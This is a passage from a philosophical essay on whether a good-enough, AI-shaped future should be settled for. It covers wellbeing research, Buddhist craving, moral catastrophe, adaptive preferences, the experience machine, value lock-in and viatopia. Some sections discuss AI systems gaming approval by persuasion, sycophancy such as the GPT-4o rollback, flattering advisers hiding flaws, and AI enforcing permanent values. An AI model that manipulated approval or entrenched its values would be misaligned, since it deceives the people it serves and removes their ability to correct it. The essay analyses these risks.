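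A questionnaire that counts difficulty in deciding as part of maximising partly measures the distress it is supposed to predict. Schwartz later revised his definition of maximising. In *On The Meaning And Measurement Of Maximization*, Cheek and Schwartz (2016) define it as aiming for the best option by searching through alternatives, and treat regret and difficulty in deciding as possible causes or results of it.

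*The wellbeing implications of maximizing* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2022) combined 683 results from 108 papers, covering 47,245 people, and found that maximisers have lower wellbeing on average. The difference was smaller when people could focus on the process of choosing instead of the outcome. *Choosing to be happy?* used a large national sample and found that older adults maximise less than younger ones, and that maximising less was associated with better wellbeing two years later. These are correlations, so a gloomy temperament might cause both the maximising and the unhappiness.

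The American results may not apply everywhere. Dolan (2025), in *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference*, reports that researchers have found the drive to put positive emotions above everything else largely confined to rich Western societies. People elsewhere might be less troubled to learn that they could be happier. Even in the United States, the finding about high standards suggests that people can want the best without suffering for it, as long as they don't agonise over what to choose.

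### Craving

Buddhists have held for over two thousand years that suffering comes from craving. In his first sermon, according to tradition, the Buddha counts not getting what one wants as a form of *dukkha*, a word that translators usually render as "suffering" but that also covers milder dissatisfaction. He traces *dukkha* to *taṇhā*, literally "thirst", which may be for pleasure, for continued existence or for something to end. He teaches that people can be free of *dukkha* if they give up this thirst, which they can do through training in conduct, concentration and understanding.

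On the Buddhist account, knowing that a better world is possible makes people suffer only if they crave it. Reaching the best possible world wouldn't end their suffering, because they would cling to what they had and dread losing it. Traditional Buddhist cosmology includes something like a good-enough future. Its gods live in heavens for immense periods and enjoy great pleasures, but they are still not free of *dukkha*, partly because their lives there will end. The Buddha recommends the same remedy to them as to everyone else, which is to give up craving.

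This needn't mean giving up on improvement. Buddhist texts have another word, *chanda*, for a desire to act that can be wholesome, such as a wish to help someone or to practise meditation. A doctor could work all her life towards a cure and calmly accept that she may not find it.

Psychologists have found evidence consistent with this, though they weren't testing Buddhist ideas. *The relationship between materialism and personal well-being* (2014) analysed 259 samples and found a correlation of −0.19 between materialism and wellbeing on the most widely used measures. This is a weak link, accounting for about 4 per cent of the differences in wellbeing between people. *A meta-analysis of the dark side of the American dream* (2023) describes nearly 30 years of evidence that people who focus on growth, relationships and health tend to have higher wellbeing, while those who focus on wealth, fame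 and beauty tend to have lower wellbeing. So what people want seems to matter, as well as how much they want it. But this isn't quite the Buddhist distinction, because a person can crave love as desperately as money.

Some kinds of suffering can't be relieved just by changing how people think, and require better conditions. In one discourse the Buddha compares an ordinary person in pain to someone hit by two arrows, the bodily pain and the distress about it. Training removes only the distress. A man with toothache may learn to bear it calmly, but he still needs a dentist, and a society that taught him meditation instead of treating him would leave him suffering. It also matters who changes the mind. Someone who trains herself to crave less has chosen to do so, unlike a person whose desires an AI has edited to stop her complaining.

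### Improvement without pain

Pearce would keep people's desire for something better but change how it feels. He distinguishes three kinds of motivation. Some people with lifelong depression are motivated only by differences between bad feelings and worse ones. Most of us are motivated by a mixture of pleasure and pain. Our descendants would be motivated only by what he calls gradients of bliss, the differences between good feelings and even better ones.

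For example, suppose that moods today range from −10 to 10, where 0 is hedonic zero, and that genetic changes shift the range to between 20 and 40. A woman in this society learns that it could be organised better. Her mood falls from 35 to 28, and the drop gives her a reason to act. Pearce would keep the tendency of moods to return to their usual level, so she would get used to each improvement, as we do, and then be ready to look for the next.

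One worry is that such people would be too content to leave a local optimum. Pearce argues that the opposite is more likely, because happier people tend to explore more and respond to a wider range of rewards than depressed people do, which makes them less likely to get stuck. They might also find it easier to get through a worse period on the way to something better. To reach H, the society at C would have to live through F, and people whose mood never fell below 20 could bear F much more easily than we could. However, Pearce is comparing happy and depressed people today, and the comparison may not extend to people far happier than anyone now alive.

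We also don't know whether a fall from 35 to 28 would be painless. Brickman and colleagues thought that ordinary pleasures seem duller after a peak, and a similar contrast might make a smaller bliss unpleasant. If it did, her mood would no longer be at 28, by the scale's definition, and the genetic changes would have failed. A painless fall therefore depends on whether anyone can build a mind that notices a loss strongly enough to act on it but isn't bothered by it. Gloor's tranquilism holds that craving a change is what makes an experience bad, so on that view the woman at 28 suffers a little if she craves being back at 35, however pleasant she would say she feels.

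### What is left of the claim

Knowing that something better is possible does not always cause suffering. People can want it and work towards it without suffering for lack of it. But in a large society of people with minds like ours, some will very likely be distressed because they believe they have missed something better.

The weaker version gives us little reason to think that a society closer to the global optimum would contain less of this distress. The amount depends on what people believe they could have had, how much they want it and how often they think about it. The graduates with higher salaries were less satisfied. Some of this suffering could remain even at the optimum, because people can long for things that aren't possible.

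Lock-in might even reduce the suffering that comes from knowing something better is possible. In 2002 Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported an experiment in which photography students could keep one of their two best prints. Students who were free to swap their print later liked it less than those who were not. People may likewise come to terms more easily with a world they can no longer change, though choosing a photograph is very different from choosing a civilisation. If so, an AI that locked in a good-enough future could spare its inhabitants some of the pain of comparing it with better ones by closing those off.

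## Whether the approval of its inhabitants shows that a future is good

If everyone in a future called it a utopia, that would count in its favour, but many past societies also thought well of themselves. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet they were proud of being civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice. Williams (2015) uses this example in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* to argue that our own society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it.

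### Wrongs that a whole society can miss

Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing shared by many members of a society. Like 80,000 Hours, he argues from the record of past societies, nearly all of which committed such wrongs. He adds that many of the people involved probably believed they were doing right, and that they, like us, could see how much progress they had made but not how much remained.

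His other argument doesn't depend on history. He asks the reader to imagine that all their favourite political causes have triumphed. Even this society could be badly wrong about who matters morally, how harshly to punish people or how much to help strangers. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident, on each of 15 such questions, that we aren't making a catastrophic mistake. If the questions are independent, our chance of having avoided all 15 mistakes is

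0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

We could therefore be confident about every one of our practices and still think that at least one is probably a catastrophe.

The 46 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. The chance that we had avoided every mistake would be 95 per cent if our 15 beliefs were all true or all false together, but only 25 per cent if no two mistakes could occur together. Williams thinks 46 per cent is too high, partly because some mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But mistakes can also have a common cause. For example, a society that ignores anyone who can't speak may be wrong about both animals and digital minds.

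Farmed animals are one of Williams's clearest examples. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year. Williams doesn't insist that this is the catastrophe. He also considers that abortion may be as serious as murder, or that it may be harmless and society wrongly pressures women into raising children they didn't plan. But the pig example shows why people's approval of their society can mislead, since the pigs' view isn't counted and most of the people giving theirs eat meat.

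The argument from history gets weaker as a society corrects its mistakes. Williams expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right. A future society might reach that point after centuries of free argument, but probably not if an AI had locked in the values of our time.

Williams also assumes that there are moral facts and that a whole society can be wrong about them. Someone who denies this could still say that a society is mistaken by standards its members would accept if they thought for longer.

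### What contented people could overlook

Moorhouse and MacAskill list several flaws that could persist even if everyone got most of what they wanted for themselves. One is the treatment of digital beings. A company might run a digital mind for an hour to do one task and then shut it down. If asked, the mind might truthfully say it was enjoying the work. But if death is bad in itself, and shutting down such a mind kills it, this society would be causing death on an enormous scale.

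A society could also have the wrong theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences determine how well someone's life goes. Others think that goods such as knowledge and friendship also make a life better, whether or not the person enjoys them. A third group thinks that people are well off when they get what they want. These theories mostly imply the same ways of helping someone today, because health, money and education tend to bring pleasant experiences, goods like knowledge and friendship, and what people want.

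A civilisation that can design minds would have to choose which kinds to create. It could create beings in constant bliss who have no friends and learn nothing, or a society of artists and explorers. If experience is all that matters, the second choice would waste resources by comparison. Both populations might be delighted with their lives, so their approval can't show whether experience is all that matters. Anyone who treats approval as proof has already come close to accepting the theory that wellbeing is getting what one wants.

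The wrong population size is even easier to miss, because people who never exist can't object. A bad division of space resources might cause a public scandal at first but go unnoticed after a few centuries. Most people today rarely think about who first fenced off the land under their house, although people whose ancestors lost that land often think about it.

### Learning to like what one has

Sometimes people notice a lack but stop minding it. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people's wants shrink to fit what they can get, a society can do well by this test while offering them very little.

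Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. They form without the person noticing, whereas in what he calls character planning, someone deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Buddhist might.

A survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, found that 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 per cent of widows said so, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. The economist Amartya Sen thought the widows had learned to expect very little. A doctor could have checked their answers by examining them, but nobody can check a whole civilisation's approval in that way.

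The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert region of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about these conditions, because they knew of no other way to live. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to protest to local officials.

People can accept their circumstances without having adaptive preferences. In 2002 the philosopher Uma Narayan argued that veiled women in a Muslim community in Delhi disliked some things about veiling, valued others, and knew the consequences of refusing. They had made a bargain with few good options, and a survey that asked only whether they accepted the veil would not have shown this. Some adaptation is also healthy. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the idea, and are probably better off.

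One way to test for sour grapes, where people reject something because they can't have it, is to make it available and see whether they still refuse it. The women in Nussbaum's example judged their lives differently once they learned that life could be different, so their earlier acceptance was poor evidence that they lived well. After lock-in, nobody could run this test by changing how society works. People might also grow fonder of their world because they couldn't change it, just as photography students came to like a print more when they couldn't swap it.

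In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), even showing people an alternative might not help. The state grows people in bottles, stunts those it intends for menial work, and plays recordings to sleeping children to teach them to be glad of their caste. Adults have plenty of sex and entertainment, and a drug for bad moods. When an outsider reads *Romeo and Juliet* to one of the most restless citizens, the man laughs at the lovers' troubles. The state made sure that these people would never want what they lack, so they had no such desire to give up.

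### The experience machine

Nozick, who proposed the framework of many utopias, also devised the best-known thought experiment about whether a life can lack something that the person living it would never notice. In it, an experience machine can give people any experiences they like, so they might feel that they are writing a great novel or falling in love while they float in a tank. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, people enter for life and forget having entered. Everyone else can enter too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

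People inside Nozick's experience machine would probably say that their lives were wonderful. If we still have good reason not to enter, their approval doesn't show that they are living well. Most people say they would refuse. Weijers (2013) reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that 66 out of 79 first-year students preferred reality when given Nozick's scenario.

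But they may have preferred the life they already had. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported an experiment that reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives inside a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

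Weijers then designed a scenario to favour neither side. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. The students had to say where, for his own good, he should spend the rest of his life. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) used the same scenario but made both lives equally enjoyable.

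In a later test reported in *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asked American adults whether they should enter a machine for their own good. He told another group that their friends and family had already entered their own machines.

| Choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Stay inside, knowing nothing about life outside | 46% |
| Stay inside, when real life is in prison | 87% |
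| Stay inside, when real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, with a more enjoyable life in the machine | 55% |
| Boris, with equally enjoyable lives | 10% |
| Enter the machine in the 2019 test | 42% |
| Enter in the 2019 test, after friends and family have gone | 68% |

If people cared only about being in touch with reality, it shouldn't matter much whether they started inside the machine or outside it. The results suggest that it does, and De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they are used to. His evidence is limited, since each group had only about 24 students. The prison result is also weak evidence about familiarity, because almost anyone would want to avoid prison.

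Attachment to the status quo doesn't seem to explain the whole refusal either. Weijers's 2019 talk breaks down the difference of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and the one about Boris. About 12 points came from making the machine as familiar to Boris as reality, another 12 from having people choose for a stranger, and about 16 from removing distractions, such as the worry that the machine might break.

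Rowland's result suggests that people value reality, at least when they don't have to give up any pleasure for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. He replies that they also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. But someone only slightly inclined to think that reality matters should also choose it if they lose no pleasure, so we can't tell from this result how much pleasure people would give up for reality.

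The 2019 test suggests that many people refuse because they don't want to lose the people they love. Wanting to keep one's friends isn't an irrational bias, and it also gives people a reason to reject a future in which they would be just as happy with artificial friends who felt nothing for them, even if they would never find out.

De Brigard's explanation weakens Nozick's argument, but it also weakens approval as evidence that a future is good. If people tend to prefer whatever life they are used to, the inhabitants of almost any comfortable future will prefer theirs. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that risk aversion may also affect people's choices. A cautious person in a mediocre utopia could vote to keep it only because she feared any change would make things worse.

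### When an AI can produce the approval

An AI that tries to please people can improve their world or change what they think of it. Suppose people rate their society at 6 out of 10, and each extra point takes 10 units of resources if the AI builds better homes but only 2 if it persuades people that their homes are fine. The AI could use 20 units to raise the rating to 8 by building, or 8 units to raise it to 10 by persuasion without building anything. It wouldn't need to intend any deception. If its developers rewarded whatever raised the rating, training could favour persuasion because it worked.

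AI systems are already good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

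The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How far they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

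These effects mostly faded. Among participants surveyed again a median of 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments also measured opinions about policies, which are probably easier to change than what someone wants from life. But each participant had only a few short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. A system that talked to people every day from childhood could renew its influence before it faded.

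Flattery is a simpler way to win approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. The company thought one cause was extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more, even though its advice arguably made them behave worse.

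AI advisers could also hide particular flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people might train their advisers, perhaps without admitting it to themselves, to give convenient answers, for example that digital beings are mere tools. Citizens who asked these advisers whether their society had a blind spot would then hear that it didn't.

### In defence of people's own verdicts

Still, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic reason not to let someone wiser decide whether people live well. Each person cares most about her own life and knows far more about it than anyone else can. A planner may know that a woman earns little and lives in a small flat, but not that she turned down a better job to live near her sister.

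People have also often done terrible harm by overriding others' judgments of their own lives. Canadian officials took Indigenous children from their parents and sent them to boarding schools, supposedly for the children's own good. Until 1973 American psychiatrists officially classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, whatever gay people said about themselves. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that once a ruler claims to know what people's "real" selves want, he can ignore what they say and oppress them in their own name.

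Expertise doesn't seem to help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which philosophers responded to several versions of the experience machine thought experiment. They were only slightly more consistent than other people, and about as likely to ignore its conditions.

Williams also gives people's experience a large role, although he thinks whole societies can be badly wrong. He criticises the American Congress for writing the prohibition of alcohol into the constitution, because this made it hard to repeal for later legislators, who would know more about its effects. He would rather have laws expire unless people who have lived under them choose to keep them.

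Many past catastrophes also continued because nobody with power asked the victims. A vote among everyone in Virginia in 1800, including enslaved people, would have shown far more opposition to slavery than a vote among landowners. So one response to unreliable approval is to ask more people rather than disregard approval.

Mill's argument is strongest when people judge their own lives. A man may know better than anyone whether his marriage is happy, but this gives him no special insight into how life goes for the pigs he eats or the digital mind that does his accounts. When he calls his society a utopia, he is judging both his own life and how society treats everyone else, and we have much less reason to defer to him about the second.

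### What people would say if they knew more

One compromise is to ask what people would approve of if they had the relevant facts and had thought carefully about them. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. For example, a thirsty woman might want to drink some water because she doesn't know it is dirty, but her informed self would know and would want her not to drink it. This approach bases the judgement on her own values while allowing that she can be mistaken about what serves them.

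The proposal works well for dirty water, but it is harder to apply to whole lives. The philosopher David Sobel asked in 1994 how anyone could know what each possible life is like to live. Part of the experience of growing up Amish may be knowing little about other ways of life. Someone who had first lived as a film star couldn't have quite that experience, and the order in which she tried the two lives might affect which she preferred.

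A fully informed person might also be so unlike us that her preferences would no longer be a good guide to what suits us. If an AI predicts what we would approve of after reflection, we have to trust its prediction. An AI with slightly wrong values could mistakenly predict that we would approve of the world it has made, without intending to deceive us.

A more modest test uses the approval of actual people but takes into account how they came to give it. Their approval counts for more if they know how others live, can criticise their society without punishment and can leave or change it. It also counts for more if it would survive their learning what shaped their wants. For example, a woman who discovers that her AI adviser has been flattering her for years may reconsider her approval. Checking for this would expose much of the influence that AI systems could have through persuasion.

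Huxley's citizens could still pass the last part of the test. If someone told them how the state had conditioned them, many would probably be grateful. We could object that the state gave them no chance to become people who would mind, but parents also shape their children before they can consent. Part of the difference is that good parents want their children to be able to question what they learned, while the state in the novel tries to make sure its citizens never do.

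### Who has no vote

Even careful and well-informed approval comes only from those who are asked. Animals can't answer a survey, but we can observe what they choose. In 1965 a British government committee advised against keeping hens on fine wire because it thought the wire would hurt their feet. When researchers later let hens choose between floors, the hens preferred the fine wire. Such tests can correct our guesses about what animals prefer, but only among the options we offer them, so a hen that chooses one cage over another might still prefer not to live in a cage.

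Digital minds might be able to say whether they approve of their society, but counting their answers would be difficult. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people approve of their society, and someone makes 10,000 copies of a contented digital mind and gives each copy a vote. Approval rises from 40 per cent to about 95 per cent without anybody changing their opinion. If digital minds had no vote, their owners could approve of almost any treatment of them.

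People who don't yet exist have no say in what the future is like, so whoever decides which people to create also decides who will later judge the result. An AI that created only people who would love its world could win unanimous approval without persuading anyone.

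## Whether to settle for a good-enough future or keep improving it

A good-enough future could last forever, or it could be a stage on the way to something better. The difference matters most on views that count value in proportion to resources. In an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill, a permanent common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on such a view, where a best feasible future is worth 1. If the same society had an even chance of later becoming a best feasible future, it would be worth about 0.5, even if daily life in its first century were the same. Someone who holds such a view could therefore welcome a common-sense utopia but strongly oppose making it permanent.

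### Whether people can correct AI fast enough

The conjecture about a slightly misaligned AI applies if its values become permanent. If AI systems instead spread gradually and people can keep changing them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the systems faster than the systems gain influence.

Suppose AI systems make 1 per cent of a society's important decisions and their share doubles every year. After six years they make 64 per cent. If people halve the error in the systems' values every two years, an eighth of it is left by then. If each halving takes six years, half is left. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either rate. The amount of error left also depends on how large it was at the start.

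People already live with companies and political parties whose aims differ from theirs, and they use laws and public criticism to keep those groups' behavior roughly acceptable. The same methods might work on AI. But they work now partly because no company or government is stronger than all the others combined, and an AI that became that strong could ignore both laws and criticism.

Another worry is that AI could improve on today's institutions and still prevent further improvement. Advanced AI may be humanity's last good chance to get its values right, because any errors that remain afterwards could be permanent. If so, we should compare the AI's world with the one people could have had if they had used that chance well, and not only with ours.

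People can only correct errors they notice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in a model of people with personalised AI assistants. An assistant fits its user closely, so she trusts it and uses it more. Its growing influence then holds her to the preferences it learned from her past. If it also flatters her, she is less likely to notice that it no longer fits. She could overrule it at any time but may never see a reason to. The paper did not observe real users, but if its result holds for them, some errors won't shrink at all, however slowly AI spreads.

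### How lock-in could happen

MacAskill has compared history to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools and sets. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes this comparison and says that a key part of MacAskill's argument rests on three contentious claims. A sceptic could add that history has never become fixed in this way. Empires and religions have changed or vanished, so the effects of our choices may fade too.

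MacAskill replies to this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He points out that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. Past rulers lost control because they died, couldn't choose the next generation's values, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably serve their goals. Technology might remove all these limits.

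A world government that wanted its constitution to last could train an AI to enforce it and build every police and military robot to obey that AI. The government could store copies of the AI in many places. As newer versions learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. This method works only if people can give an AI exactly the goal they intend. If they get the goal slightly wrong, they could lock in the mistake.

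Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design citizens who would never want to rebel. Ordinary people might make their own beliefs unshakeable to prove their loyalty to a religion or a party. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them for as long as they like. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that countries could use AI to make promises they can't take back, such as a promise to retaliate after an attack even if doing so would hurt them too.

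A government wouldn't need all these powers at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. Five such steps would take 310 years. But if each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, the leaders would have only a 59 per cent chance of completing all five. Their rule could last indefinitely only if the risk of failure kept shrinking from one step to the next.

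Nobody has seen permanent lock-in, so the evidence for it is indirect. People have often tried to lock in their values. In 1209, for example, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. This shows that rulers can wipe out a rival set of values, but it isn't evidence that they can preserve their own for a million years.

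*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) contains a mathematical proof about false beliefs. People learn from an AI that has learned from them, so they can count the same evidence twice without realising it. Suppose 100 people each give the AI's opinion a weight of *a*, and the AI gives each of theirs a weight of *b*. An opinion that travels from the AI to the people and back grows stronger if

100 × *a* × *b* > 1.

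This holds whenever both weights are above 0.1, so even people who heavily discount the AI's opinion could become certain of something false. However, the proof covers beliefs rather than values, and other forces pull people away from a shared error. How those forces interact with the loop is an open question.

MacAskill expects this century to reduce the variance in how good the future might be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement, but even a much smaller one would make it worth asking what people should aim for while they can still change course.

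### A fixed ideal, step-by-step repair and viatopia

One approach is to design an ideal society and build it. But later generations have found most of the famous designs appalling. More's *Utopia*, for example, has slaves. Committing permanently to any one design would prevent people from correcting its mistakes.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers fight the most urgent evils one at a time instead of pursuing an ultimate good. People can agree that hunger is bad more easily than they can agree on what a perfect society would be like. When a small reform fails, they can usually undo it and learn from it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has a similar ideal, "protopia", a society that gets slightly better each year.

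Step-by-step repair suits anyone who cares most about the suffering that remains, but it can leave a society at a local optimum. In the earlier example of nine possible arrangements, a society would move from A to C and then stop, although H is better. Step-by-step repair also depends on people being able to undo their mistakes, which lock-in would prevent.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, proposes viatopia as a third aim. A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. More precisely, its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. People can aim for a viatopia without knowing what the best future is, just as lost travellers can climb to higher ground and look around without knowing where they should end up. By this definition, a fairly poor and quarrelsome society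 could be a viatopia if it was likely to improve enough. On a linear view, a permanent common-sense utopia could not be one.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) provisionally lists what a viatopia might need, including wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People should also keep many possible futures open, reflect on their values and debate in ways that favor better arguments. The arrangements that protect all this should be hard to overturn, so even a viatopia has to lock in a few things.

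MacAskill's main argument against only fixing urgent problems is that advanced AI will bring many huge problems at once. People could speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to become wiser and better at working together. Both choices address an urgent problem, so people can't decide between them just by aiming to fix urgent problems.

Simon, a commenter on the essay, asked for cases where protopians and viatopians would act differently. The governance of space may be one. Nobody suffers today because of who will own distant star systems, so a protopian, who works on urgent evils, has little reason to think about it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* treats the governance of space as a way to keep options open.

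Simon also suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, might be the best route to a viatopia. Toby Ord replied that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. That could be true of a world with one very rich person and eight billion miserable ones. Simon agreed that redistribution would have to be a large part of the plan.

Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. A partial answer in MacAskill's essay is that some things help whatever the goal, as a good education helps a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do. But it is easier to say what helps a society reach its goals than what helps it choose good ones. Wealth and technology would also help a dictator, and Mathers noticed that the essay doesn't mention the concentration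 of power.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, raised a related problem in the same comments. MacAskill wants better arguments to win, but people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well, and that AI may make this worse. He suspects that a solution would require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works, convincing enough for everyone to accept. If he is right, a society could have everything else on the list and still end up with a bad future because it reflected poorly on its values.

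Some readers of Forethought's newsletter doubted that humanity could have such a discussion, or have it in time. One proposed viatopia "all the way down", in which people never treat any answer about how to live as final. This would protect them from choosing a narrow future that only seemed excellent. But they might also keep waiting for something better, like the owner of the ever-improving wine, who never drinks it because it would be better tomorrow. Unlike her, they could enjoy good lives in the meantime, so they would lose much less by waiting.

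People could also combine the approaches. Charbel Raphael suggests many local experiments, a budget for solving the most pressing problems, and viatopia as a shared culture. He thinks the shared culture would be the hardest part, because shared values usually come from history rather than design.

### Whether reflection or trade would take a society the rest of the way

A society that can still change might not improve. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two ways it could. They point out that people can hit a small target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

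After reflection, nearly everyone might find the right moral view and want to act on it. But while people already agree that health and wealth are good, they may find that their goals differ once everyone has plenty of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people who set off from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. AI advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and still help each of them pursue their own goals further.

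Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, they could disagree about which experiences are best and so want to fill the universe with different things.

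Great wealth might make people more generous, because they would run out of things to want for themselves, but today's billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year.

Trade between people with different moral views looks more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority thinks value grows in proportion to resources. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted, and the minority would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion.

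Trade helps much less when groups each want as many resources as possible for different purposes. If ten such groups had equal shares and thought each other's projects were worthless, each would get a tenth of what it could have had. They might do better with a project that satisfied several of them, such as a society whose members were both blissful and wise, but groups with very exact goals would rarely find one. Trade also requires that many people have power. A dictator, or an AI that controlled everything, would not need to bargain with people whose moral views might be better.

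Threats could turn bargaining into a disaster. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for the things he values. Either way, he would think the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

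On views that give suffering great weight, or that set a low limit on value and count goods and bads separately, the future could lose most of its value if a few threats were carried out. Good people might also be the least willing to make threats, and so lose the most to extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats closely, and they aren't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that prevented threats.

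If people could prevent such threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade might lead to a mostly-great future on every kind of view they consider except linear ones. MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he personally estimates it at 5 to 10 per cent.

### A safe plan and an ambitious one

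A society that can't count on improving later may have to choose between a good-enough future and a gamble on something better. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this choice with a safe plan and an ambitious one. The safe plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

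We can also score the plans on each of the three moral views separately, if we again count a near-best future as 1. The dystopia is still worth −10,000 on the view that limits only how good things can be, and −1 on the other two. On the view with both limits, where common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the safe plan is worth

0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.77.

| Moral view | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
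|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

Someone who gives each of the three views a one-third chance, rather than being sure of one, has to combine their figures, and so must decide how a unit of value on one view compares with a unit on another. The simplest method is to average the figures as they stand. Common-sense utopia then has a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.533, so it is as good as a 53 per cent chance of a best feasible future with extinction otherwise. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54 per cent, which doesn't match their own table.) Someone who averages this way should therefore prefer a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia, although most people would probably refuse it.

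The table below compares direct averaging with three other ways to put the views on a common scale. The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

| What the views are assumed to agree on | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The gap between the worst future and the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
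| How bad a given torment is, and how good a given joy is on the two views that limit good | 167 | 1,667 |

With the method in the first row, someone would choose the safe plan even if they gave the view that limits only good things a 1 in 5,000 chance and split the rest evenly between the other two views. With the method in the last row, the linear view dominates instead.

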